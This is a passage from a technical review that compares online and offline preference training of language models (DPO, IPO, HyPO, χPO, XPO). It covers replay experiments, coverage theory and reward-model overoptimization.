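The team measured quality as the win rate against a fixed opponent, a policy trained online with the gold model's own labels. At equal KL divergence, online training generally had the higher win rate. It also reached a higher peak on every dataset, with larger margins on summarization and helpfulness than on Chat Arena and harmlessness. The peaks matter because much of an offline policy's KL divergence could come from changes that don't improve quality, and a developer who only wanted the best responses wouldn't care how far the policy had diverged.

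The online lead is more convincing because the offline runs covered more settings. The offline results combine runs with three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and training lengths of 4,000 and 20,000 steps. The online runs used a single configuration, although earlier work had tuned it extensively for summarization. However, online training had the advantage of more compute, since it also had to train the proxy and generate every response. The evaluation prompts came from the training data, so the experiments don't show whether the lead carries over to new prompts.

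### New responses also change the competition

Even with the same loss, online and offline IPO can have different optimal policies. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, worked out the difference. If a policy $\mu$ generated the fixed pairs, the optimal offline policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(p(y \succ \mu \mid x)/\beta\big),$$

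where $p(y \succ \mu \mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a response from $\mu$. In online IPO, the policy competes with itself, so $\pi$ takes the place of $\mu$. The solution is then a Nash equilibrium: a policy that is its own best opponent once the KL penalty is included.

This can matter a great deal when the dataset's responses are poor. Suppose preferences follow Bradley–Terry and two good responses have rewards of 3 and 5. Against dataset responses with a reward of 0, they win 95% and 99% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO then multiplies the better response's odds relative to the other by only 1.5. Against a policy whose responses have a reward of 4, they win 27% and 73% of the time, and the factor is about 100. Offline IPO on poor responses therefore barely separates good answers from very good ones.

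DPO avoids this complication when preferences follow Bradley–Terry, because the usual KL-penalised optimum solves both versions. Some of the gap that Tang and colleagues found could therefore be specific to IPO.

### Replaying the online run in a different order

The gap may arise because online training exposes the policy to a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from the online run, along with the proxy's labels, and trained a new copy of the starting model offline on that data.

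Replaying the pairs in their original order should reproduce the online run, since the same model goes through the same updates. The training statistics stayed within about 0.1% of the online run's for most of training, and the final policy performed about as well. But losing one or two batches, or splitting the same text into different tokens, made the two runs diverge sharply.

The team then shuffled the saved pairs, which numbered about 128,000 at the default settings (4,000 updates on 32 pairs each). The prompts, responses and labels were the same as in the online run, and only the order changed. If the range of responses explained the online advantage, training on the shuffled pairs should have worked about as well as the online run. But it did little better than ordinary offline training on most of the data, even after the team tried several learning rates and values of $\beta$.

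This result also suggests that the change in competition doesn't fully explain the gap, because the shuffled data include all the comparisons between strong responses that the online policy learned from late in training.

Shuffling breaks the match between the policy and its data. In the online run, the policy trains on each pair when it is reasonably likely to generate both responses. After shuffling, it may train early on pairs it would almost never generate at that stage, and late on pairs from the start of the run. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the match doesn't have to be exact.

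Shuffled replay came much closer to online training on Chat Arena than on the other tasks, which suggests that the range of responses mattered more than their order on Chat Arena. Even so, shuffled replay doesn't save compute, because it needs the data from a completed online run.

The experiment adapts a 2021 design by Ostrovski and colleagues, in which a passive agent learned from the stream of data that an active agent produced while playing Atari games. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) extends the design to agents that also learn a model of their environment. Neither study involves language models, but they suggest that learning passively from another learner's experience also causes problems outside preference optimization.

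### Pairs from a better policy

Shuffling can also put poor responses from the beginning of the run at the end of training, where they may undo earlier progress. Tang and colleagues therefore built a dataset without early responses. They sampled both responses in every pair from the final online policy and had the gold model label the pairs, so the responses and labels should have been better than most of those used in the online run. Offline training on this dataset improved only slightly on the starting model, even after 20,000 steps.

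In theory it should have worked much better. Replacing $\mu$ in the formula above with the final online policy gives the equation that online IPO solves. If the online run had converged and the proxy had agreed with the gold model, the optimal offline policy would have been the online policy. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails because it assumes the data can include every possible response. In practice, samples from a well-trained policy cover only a small fraction of those responses.

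The IPO loss may explain why this matters, since it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios in a pair. Two samples from the final policy may both be far better than anything the starting model usually writes, but the loss doesn't reward the policy for making both more likely. The policy can therefore learn to rank them correctly and still generate much the same responses as before.

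The team also varied how close the responses were to the starting model and how much they differed from each other. The gold model labelled all the pairs.

| Source of the two responses | Any from near the starting model? | Large contrast within pairs? | Offline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Yes, both | No | Good |
| Starting model and online policy after 800 steps | Yes, one | Yes | Good; better or worse than the original data depending on the task |
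| Online policy after 800 and after 4,000 steps | No | Yes | Poor |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, sampled twice | No | No | Poor |

A large contrast between responses didn't help when both came from trained policies. Drawing at least one response from the starting model helped, probably because it made the data partly on-policy at the beginning of training. Offline training could then make one solid improvement, much like the first stage of an online run. For a team limited to offline training, these results favour pairs sampled from its own starting model over pairs from a much better one.

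### Better at ranking, worse at writing

A policy trained with IPO can also act as a classifier by picking the response whose probability has risen more, or fallen less, relative to the starting model. If online training works better because the proxy is a better classifier than the offline policy, making the policy a more accurate classifier should improve its responses.

The proxy was the better classifier. It reached 70–90% accuracy in training, depending on the task, while offline policies of the same size peaked at around 70%. It was also more accurate than either kind of policy on responses from the online run. Tang and colleagues note that the proxy has an advantage because it takes both responses as input at once, and that a model scoring each response separately would allow a more controlled comparison.

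Accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a policy wrote, though. On the original pairs, offline policies chose correctly 60–70% of the time and online policies less than 50%, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline runs alone, accuracy was almost unrelated to win rate.

The IPO loss helps explain how a policy can rank responses well without writing good ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is minimized when the winner's log-ratio exceeds the loser's by 5. The policy can reach this gap by keeping the winner's log-probability fixed and lowering the loser's by 5. It can also lower the winner's by 5 and the loser's by 10, which gives the same loss but leaves the winner with 0.7% of its original probability. The lost probability goes to other responses, which nobody has judged.

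The probability of the original winning responses fell in every experiment, and it fell most with offline training. This may not harm an online policy, because training can move probability towards better responses that were never in the dataset. An offline policy gets no feedback on the responses that gain probability.

The team also tested whether policies could rank pairs of their own responses. None of the policies, including those trained online, did significantly better than chance. If preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the optimal policy would rank every pair correctly, so all the trained policies were probably far from the optimum. We can therefore infer little about runs like these from proofs that online and offline training share an optimum.

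### Imitating only the winners

Tang and colleagues tested whether the gap comes from contrasting good and bad responses rather than from using old ones. They replaced IPO with best-of-2 training, which teaches the model to imitate the winner of each pair and ignores the loser.

With this loss, online training still beat offline training on two of the three datasets discussed. On Chat Arena, the two methods performed about equally, with offline training slightly ahead at high KL divergence. Imitating the preferred responses may be enough for that dataset.

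The replay result changed more. With best-of-2, training on the shuffled online data matched online training quite well at the KL divergences the runs covered. The range of responses could therefore account for most of the gap with this loss, although it couldn't with IPO. Raising the probability of a good response is useful whether or not the policy would currently write it, but learning from the contrast between two responses seems to depend much more on how likely the policy is to write both.

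The shuffled IPO experiment shows that a wide range of responses isn't enough for a contrastive loss, but it doesn't show that data order matters for every kind of preference training.

### Larger policies

The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as policies grew, but it persisted at 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online training and shuffled replay narrowed much faster on two of three datasets, while Tang and colleagues found no clear trend on Chat Arena. So as policies grow, the range of responses may explain more of the online advantage, and their exact order less.

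As they increased model size, the team also reduced the batch size from 32 to 16 and then 8, trained for fewer steps, and fine-tuned the largest starting model on only about half the data. They kept the 770-million-parameter proxy, which may have limited the larger online policies. They expected a larger proxy to improve online performance and widen the gap again, but it would require more compute.

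The team used three sizes of an older model family that wasn't state of the art even in 2024, so it would be risky to extrapolate to current systems. Their gold judge was also a neural network from the same family as the proxy, and its choices may be easier to learn than people's.

### Fresh labels and frozen labels

Guo and colleagues' online runs used fresh labels from PaLM 2-L as well as fresh responses. The advantage they found for online training extended beyond DPO and summarization. Human raters, who scored quality from 1 to 5, also preferred responses from the online-trained models on two other tasks and with two other losses, IPO and SLiC, the latter of which stops pushing the two responses apart once the preferred one leads by a set margin.

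| Task and loss | Online preferred | Offline preferred | Online quality | Offline quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, DPO | 64% | 8% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Summarization, IPO | 65% | 4% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| Summarization, SLiC | 71% | 2% | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 59% | 20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60% | 4% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

The advantage is unlikely to be specific to DPO, because the results are consistent across losses. But the quality of the judge still matters. When PaLM 2-XS provided the labels, both Gemini Pro and human raters found that online DPO no longer beat offline DPO on summarization. The human raters gave online DPO an average score of 3.41 and offline DPO 3.46.

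Online training sometimes kept its advantage even with a weak model labeling the responses. On helpfulness, the team trained PaLM 2-S with labels from the smaller PaLM 2-XS, and Gemini Pro rated the online model above the offline one in 59% of cases. With labels from PaLM 2-L, this rose to 89%.

The training curves also show overoptimization, although the team didn't compare models at equal KL divergence. On summarization, offline DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply at around 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving and overtook offline DPO after about 4,000. Offline training would therefore look much better at a good early checkpoint than at the last one, and the team used the best checkpoint of each method for the human comparison.

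Calandriello and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter preference model on about 93,000 existing comparisons of summaries, froze it, and used it to label new responses from a 770-million-parameter policy, so training used no new human or AI judgments. When PaLM 2 judged the results, online DPO and IPO both clearly outperformed their offline versions across a range of KL penalties.

This supports the claim that online training can outperform offline training with a fixed set of labels, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The preference model was about four times the size of the policy, so the online runs benefited from what a larger network had learned from the human data. The online policies also trained on prompts from XSum, the collection of news articles that supplied the test prompts, whereas the offline policies trained on existing comparisons based on Reddit posts.

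The team thought the setting strongly favoured online methods because the starting model could already write good summaries. A preference model can only reward good responses that the policy produces, and this policy produced them from the first step. A weaker starting model might have gained less from online methods.

Algorithms also differed widely even when they all sampled online. Online IPO won 61% of comparisons with online DPO and 79% of those with a standard reinforcement learning baseline. A variant of online IPO that sampled from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model did about as well as online IPO, which is more evidence that responses don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

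### Later comparisons with the same loss

Online training also did better in most of the more recent experiments with larger models and with DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) used DPO for both online and offline training on summarization, and online training again did better. Lanchantin and colleagues removed the initial mismatch between model and data and found that online DPO beat offline DPO by a wide margin on an 8-billion-parameter model.

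A smaller experiment suggests how much fixing the initial mismatch helps on its own. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) describes DPO training on either an existing set of counselling comparisons or pairs generated by the base model, with the same learning rate, batch size and single pass through the data. The paper calls the self-generated pairs online, but they come from one round of sampling and are not refreshed during training.

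Training on self-generated pairs gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model consistently higher win rates than training on the existing pairs, but at 8 billion parameters it only matched the best checkpoint trained on the existing pairs. At both sizes, performance rose and then fell during training on the existing pairs, and was steadier with self-generated pairs. Several rounds of sampling and training did much better than one, so matching the data to the starting model captured only part of the available gain.

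The best source of data may also depend on the model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports that in DPO training, on-policy pairs work better for some models and off-policy pairs for others. It attributes this to models passing through stages of alignment in which they need different mixtures of diversity and quality.

### A replay test from 2026

The closest recent counterpart to the shuffled-replay experiment uses mathematics and logic puzzles. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved all the responses from 1,000 steps of online reinforcement learning on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with rewards from an answer checker. They then trained new copies of the base model on those responses in different orders.

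The copies learned by imitation, raising the probability of every saved response, correct or incorrect, without using the rewards. Training on the responses in their original order, with one update per batch, reproduced almost the whole learning curve of the online run. Training on them in shuffled order levelled off below the online run. In reverse order, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as the copy reached the earlier, worse responses.

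So order mattered here even without a contrastive loss, whereas in the best-of-2 experiment shuffled replay matched online training. The two setups differ in too many ways to identify the reason. It may be that best-of-2 trains the model to imitate only the better of two responses, while Sheng and colleagues trained it to imitate every response, including the many wrong answers from early in training.

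Repeating the original reinforcement learning updates on the saved data worked much worse than imitation. Without a correction for the difference between the copy and the original policy, accuracy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero by step 100. For a given prompt, those updates push the copy $\hat\pi$ to increase a multiple of

$$-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t^+ \,\|\, \hat\pi\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t \,\|\, \hat\pi\big),$$

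where $\pi_t$ is the policy that generated the saved responses and $\pi_t^+$ is the same policy restricted to correct ones. The first term pulls the copy towards correct responses. The second pushes it away from the policy that generated the data. While the two policies are identical, that push has no effect, but once they differ it can amplify the difference with every update.

IPO was less fragile in this respect. When Tang and colleagues replayed their online run in order, they got a similar final policy. They think the penalty for drifting from the starting model helped contain small numerical errors.

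The two studies' results differ most for data from the end of training. Offline IPO learned very little from pairs sampled from the final online policy. But when Sheng and colleagues trained the base model repeatedly on just the last of their 1,000 batches, it came within one percentage point of the online model on three benchmarks. On one set of logic puzzles, the average gap fell from 71.9 points to 0.9. A much smaller model needed the last 50 batches to come equally close.

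The loss is a likely reason for the difference. Imitation makes all the final policy's responses more probable, so the copy moves directly towards that policy. IPO trains the model only on which of two such responses is better. Imitating samples from a well-trained policy can therefore recover most of the gains from online training, even when a contrastive loss on those samples does not.

Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the work in online reinforcement learning goes into finding a better distribution of responses, and that learning from that distribution afterwards takes comparatively little work. Their evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, where every new response received reliable feedback. A frozen preference model gives less reliable feedback as the policy drifts, so the last batch of a long preference run could contain overoptimized responses, and a model trained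 to imitate them would learn their mistakes too.

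## Why does it matter which responses the data cover?

Offline preference training can make a model more likely to produce responses that nobody has judged. Theorists describe this risk in terms of coverage, which is how well the data distribution includes the responses that the trained or optimal policy would produce. Several theorists use coverage to explain why online training tends to perform better.

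### Where the missing probability can go

The toy case that Xu and colleagues use against DPO has three possible responses to one prompt. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which the first response beat the second. Let $a$ and $b$ be the trained policy's probabilities for those two responses. The equal reference probabilities cancel, and the DPO loss becomes

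$$\log\!\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big).$$

This loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$. The policy (1, 0, 0) minimises it, but so does (0.1, 0, 0.9), which puts 90% of its probability on a response that nobody has judged and the reference model would never generate.

PPO's objective rules out the second policy because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. A policy that gives the third response 90% of the time will sample it almost immediately, and its log-ratio is infinite because the reference model gives that response zero probability. DPO's calculation never includes the third response.

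Xu and colleagues prove that, for a given preference dataset, the policies PPO can find are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. To show that every PPO solution is also a DPO solution, they substitute the PPO optimum into the DPO loss and get the reward model's loss, which is already at its minimum. The three-response case shows that some DPO solutions are not PPO solutions. PPO can still go wrong, since a policy that exploits an error in the reward model is a solution for both methods, but DPO has additional ways to fail.

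The theorem compares sets of possible solutions but doesn't predict where a training run will end. DPO starts at the reference model and usually stops after a pass or two through the data, and a language model never gives a response zero probability. Xu and colleagues therefore trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses, leaving many pairs uncompared. DPO raised the probability of one uncompared response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncompared responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low, and PPO found the optimal policy.

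### Measuring coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage by comparing two probabilities for the same response. If $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the data, it covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ when

$$\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C.$$

Their theorems assume that the reference model generated the data, so $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$.

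Suppose the reference model produces a certain response 1% of the time and the trained policy produces it half the time, so the ratio is 50. Suppose the learned reward is wrong by one point on this response and right on all others. The mean squared error is then 0.01 on the reference model's responses and 0.5 on the policy's, which is 50 times as large.

Global coverage requires a single constant $C$ to bound this ratio for every possible policy. A policy could put all its probability on any one response, so the reference model would have to give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. This is very demanding for text, because a response of 100 tokens that each have a 10% probability has a total probability of $10^{-100}$.

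Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This condition is weaker, but it can still be hard to meet because a small KL divergence allows very large ratios. With a KL divergence of 2, a policy can give 10% of its probability to a response that the reference model would produce less than once in ten billion samples.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, whereas online RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the procedure used for InstructGPT, needs only local coverage. If the learned reward has mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses, the shortfall from the best achievable objective is at most proportional to $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for DPO and $C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for online RLHF. $C_{\text{local}}$ is never larger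 than $C_{\text{global}}$ and can be far smaller.

Local coverage is enough for online RLHF because its KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, moving away from the reference model can raise the reward by at most $2R'$, so the optimal policy's penalty can't exceed that. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which is therefore at most $2R'/\beta$. This limit is loose in practice. With scores between −5 and 5 and $\beta = 0.1$, it is 100, and the local constant for such a large region could be extremely large. The theorem establishes a real difference between the methods but gives little idea of its size in a particular run.

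### How DPO's KL divergence can be infinite

Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail even when the true rewards are bounded and DPO has learned them almost perfectly on the responses that the reference model produces. Their result avoids an arguably artificial feature of the three-response case. In that case, the first response always beats the second, which under Bradley–Terry requires an infinite gap between their rewards.

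Suppose there are again three responses, and the third is impossible under the reference model. The optimal policy divides all its probability between the first two. If DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.01 on both, it still ranks them correctly and gets the gap between them exactly right. But with $\beta = 0.1$, that error makes each response's probability about 10% too low. The first two probabilities then add up to 90.5%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third response. The KL divergence from the reference model is therefore infinite, so the KL-penalised objective is minus infinity.

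IPO has the same problem even when its expected loss is minimised exactly. Minimising the loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the first two responses but not their sum, so any amount of probability can move to the third.

Song and colleagues' comparison favours RLHF because it assumes bounded scores for the reward model but not for DPO's implicit reward. They acknowledge that RLHF could fail on the same example if the reward model's scores were unbounded. They defend the difference on the grounds that developers routinely clip or normalise reward-model scores, whereas an implicit reward is a log-ratio of probabilities and has no natural limit. That seems reasonable, but it means the theorem's result depends as much on how the reward is represented and controlled as on whether the data are online or offline.

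### Adding unlabelled samples to DPO

If DPO's weakness is that it can't control the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, then sampling from the policy should help even if nobody judges the samples. Song and colleagues test this with Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of recorded pairs. It also samples responses from the current policy, uses them to estimate the KL divergence, and adds that estimate to the loss as a penalty. It needs neither a reward model nor new labels.

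The team trained Pythia models on about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, with three runs per setting. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model and method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

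HyPO improved the summaries while staying closer to the reference model. It also drifted less than DPO over five passes through the training data.

In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general conversation. HyPO's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 30.7, compared with 28.4 for DPO and 26.0 for the starting model. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the starting model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. These results are harder to interpret because HyPO also had a penalty for long responses. Because of sampling, HyPO also took 18 hours on the same hardware, compared with 3 for DPO.

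HyPO's win rate on summaries remained below published PPO results in a similar setup. Song and colleagues suggest that their theory may be incomplete and that a separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit one. Swamy and colleagues also found evidence that regularisation is only part of the explanation. Better control of the KL divergence therefore probably accounts for some, but not all, of the online advantage.

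### Covering features instead of exact responses

The data need not cover every possible string if the model can generalise. A policy that learns from comparisons of clear and unclear answers may also become more likely to give clear answers that no one has compared. Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 responses, each described by 16 numerical features, and preferences that depended only on those features. The comparisons covered the first 50 responses, and the best response was not among them. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, even as the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data fell.

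Here that fall was desirable. But in a simulation with 500 responses that shared no features, half of them in the data, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half without any information about their quality. So whether it is safe to move probability to responses outside the dataset depends on whether the recorded comparisons are informative about those responses.

### How each round improves the data for the next

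In the theorems so far, the reference model fixes coverage. In online training, the sampling distribution changes with the policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse how this affects data quality.

Kim and colleagues consider policies whose log-probabilities, relative to the starting model, depend linearly on a fixed set of features. A comparison is informative only about features on which its two responses differ. If the policy nearly always writes formal answers, pairs of its responses provide little information about whether people prefer informal ones. They therefore measure a policy's coverage by whether the features of its responses vary enough in every direction in which those of the target policy's responses vary. The target policy is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

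In each round of on-policy DPO, an oracle labels a batch of pairs from the current policy, and DPO fits a new policy to them. If the batch is large enough, the new policy is closer to the target, and policies closer to the target have a better guarantee of covering it. The next batch is therefore more informative, even though it is no larger. Ignoring constants, if $r_k$ is the distance from the target after $k$ rounds and $n$ is the number of pairs per round, then

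$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $C(r)$ is the worst coverage constant among policies within distance $r$ of the target.

In the worst case, $C(r) = e^{2r}$. Suppose this holds, the starting policy is at a distance of 3, and the first batch is just large enough to reduce the distance to 1. A second batch of the same size reduces it to 0.14 and a third to 0.06. If all three batches came from the starting policy, the distance would still be 0.58.

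The error of on-policy DPO shrinks by a constant factor in each round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. To get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the target, where $C$ is the coverage constant at the initial distance $R$, the methods need roughly the following numbers of labelled pairs, ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors:

- Any offline method that samples only from the starting policy needs at least $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case.
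- On-policy DPO needs about $\log(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, each with a batch of $C$ or $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, whichever is larger.

With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is a million pairs offline and about 39,000 online. The number of online pairs still grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ as the required precision increases, but poor coverage no longer multiplies that term. The first online batch must still be large enough to overcome the starting policy's poor coverage. Under slightly stronger assumptions, the most efficient schedule uses large batches at the beginning, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

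#### A sampler computed in advance

The team also propose mixing the policy's responses with responses from a second distribution that they compute before training. They choose it using optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics about picking the most informative measurements. The distribution spreads prompts and responses across the features so that no response's reward stays very uncertain.

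In each round, half the data come from this designed distribution and half from the current policy. The designed half makes the first estimate reasonable everywhere, which gives the resulting policy good coverage. The second round then reaches the desired accuracy with a number of pairs that no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. So in theory, carefully designed offline data could replace many rounds of sampling. The method assumes known features and requires a calculation over the possible responses to every prompt, and the team's experiments don't test it.

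#### New labels in every round

The theorem for on-policy DPO assumes that in every round an oracle labels new pairs according to the true preferences. Kim and colleagues note that if the oracle is wrong, the policy converges to the oracle's preferences instead. The theorem therefore explains why having people or a reliable AI judge compare new responses is so efficient, but not why online training outperforms offline training when its reward model was trained only on the comparisons the offline method used.

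Their analysis of reward distillation, which trains the policy to reproduce a reward model's score differences between responses, comes closer to that case. Here too, sampling from the policy gives fast convergence, and it is faster than DPO's because scores are less noisy than individual choices. But the error can't fall below the reward model's error on the target policy's responses. Better coverage helps the policy match a frozen reward model's scores but doesn't make those scores more accurate.

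In the experiment on Reddit summaries, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model labelled responses from Pythia-1.4B. The on-policy run generated and labelled new pairs in each of five rounds, while the offline run made five passes through the first round's pairs. On-policy DPO performed much better by the end, while offline DPO levelled off early and then got worse. The comparison removes any initial mismatch between the data and the model, but the on-policy run also received labels for about five times as many pairs.

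In general conversation, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 41.3 on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three passes of offline DPO. With on-policy DPO, it scored 39.8 after one round, 43.2 after two and 45.4 after three.

When Tang and colleagues trained with IPO, shuffled replay and pairs sampled from the final online policy both gave worse results than online training. Coverage theory has trouble explaining this, because in Kim and colleagues' model a policy near the target should be an excellent source of data. One likely reason for the conflict is that the model's proofs assume the optimiser finds the exact minimum of a well-behaved loss, whereas a neural network takes a limited number of steps from its starting point. Data can therefore be informative enough in principle and still be hard for the current policy to learn from.

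### Can an offline method be more cautious?

Better use of the existing data might remove some of the need to sample new responses. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that much of offline overoptimization happens because algorithms use the data badly, rather than because the data lack information. They also argue that the usual KL penalty is too weak.

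Their remedy is pessimism, a principle from offline reinforcement learning. A pessimistic method lowers its estimate of a response's reward when the data leave that reward uncertain, so the policy chooses the response only if the evidence for it is good. The KL penalty does this poorly because it grows with the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is only 6.9 for a response that has become 1,000 times as likely.

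Huang and colleagues instead use the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself. Apart from a constant shift and scaling, it equals the average ratio over the policy's responses:

$$C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

This average also measures coverage. It limits how much a reward model's error can grow from the reference model's responses to the policy's, so penalising it amounts to penalising uncertainty about the reward.

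The resulting method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. With $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it replaces $\log z$ in the loss with $z + \log z$, and it clips extreme values. The logarithm has to stay because the algebra behind DPO fails with a chi-squared penalty alone. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about 22,000 under a KL penalty, but only around 11 under the combined KL and chi-squared penalty.

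A four-response example from the paper shows why this matters. Suppose there are 100 comparisons. One familiar response has a reward of 0.5. Two rare ones each have a 0.5% probability under the reference model, and one of them is excellent while the other is worthless. There is about a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in any comparison. The data then can't distinguish the true rewards from a version in which the two rare responses are swapped. If training happens to settle on the swapped version, the formulas with $\beta = 0.1$ give these policies:

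| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 93% |
| Rare and excellent | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Rare and worthless | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 60% | 3% |
| Remaining response | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

No method could identify the excellent response from these data, but a method could have chosen the familiar one. DPO does worse than the reference model because it favors a response that nobody compared. Raising $\beta$ to about 0.2 would bring its average reward to 0.42, which is still below χPO's. Huang and colleagues show that even with the best $\beta$ for each method, DPO's shortfall shrinks far more slowly than χPO's as the dataset grows. A popular remedy, adding a term that makes the policy imitate the reference model's responses, also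 fails on an example of this kind.

χPO's guarantee requires only single-policy coverage: the data must cover the policy one hopes to match, and it doesn't matter how badly they cover the others. *SquareχPO* (2025), which develops a differentially private and robust version, attributes this to the added linear term and contrasts it with DPO's need for coverage of all policies. Song and colleagues conjecture that ordinary online RLHF can't manage with single-policy coverage either, because a KL penalty isn't strong enough. In this theory, then, a cautious offline method can need less from the data than a standard online one. The need for broad coverage comes partly from the penalty and isn't an unavoidable cost of training offline.

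The number of comparisons the guarantee requires grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the ideal $\beta$ depends on quantities a developer can't observe. If human preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, single-policy coverage is no longer enough for any method. The analysis also assumes that the pairs came from the reference model, which is often false for public datasets.

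*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) addresses the last problem. Its method, PEPO, trains several policies on separate parts of the preference data and combines them through a worst-case rule that favours responses they agree on. PEPO treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, so it doesn't need to know where the responses came from. The proof that single-policy coverage is enough applies to the tabular case, where the policy has a separate entry for every prompt and response, whereas real language models have to generalise across responses.

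Pessimism can protect a policy from its own errors, but it can't show that an untested response is excellent. In the four-response example, χPO does well by choosing the familiar response. To find the better one, someone has to try it and have it judged.

### Responses the policy never tries

Online training collects such judgments, but only on responses that the policy already produces. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail. They construct a problem with just two responses, in which the reference model rarely produces the better one. Even with correct labels, there is a substantial chance that online DPO will remain well short of the optimum for

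$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\exp\!\big(1/(8\beta)\big)$$

rounds, with one new pair per round. With $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds. The policy may never sample the better response in that time, so it never gets the label that would reveal its quality. Xie and colleagues distinguish this from the usual complaint that offline DPO lacks on-policy samples, since here the samples are perfectly on-policy and training still fails.

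Their alternative, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to online DPO. In each round, it compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference model. Besides minimizing the DPO loss, it lowers the probability of the reference model's responses, which leaves more probability for unfamiliar ones. If an unfamiliar response turns out to be good, the policy has found an improvement, and if it is bad, the label helps rule it out. Some researchers do the opposite in offline DPO, adding an imitation term that raises the probability of the reference model's responses. That caution makes sense when no more labels are coming, but XPO can favor unfamiliar responses because the next label can correct a mistake.

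XPO's guarantee depends on whether some single distribution could cover all the policies under consideration, even if nobody knows that distribution in advance. This can be a much easier condition to meet than good coverage by the reference model, which the guarantee doesn't require.

The experimental evidence is more limited. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a separate preference model to label new responses. XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the bonus. Both leads are smaller than the 3 to 4 points by which the team warns that results on these benchmarks can differ between training runs with different random seeds.

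## Does it matter how far the best responses lie from the starting model?

Fresh samples help most when the starting model rarely produces the best responses, and make little difference when it often does. But if the model almost never produces a good response, its samples may contain nothing useful to reinforce.

### A toy problem with a near and a far optimum

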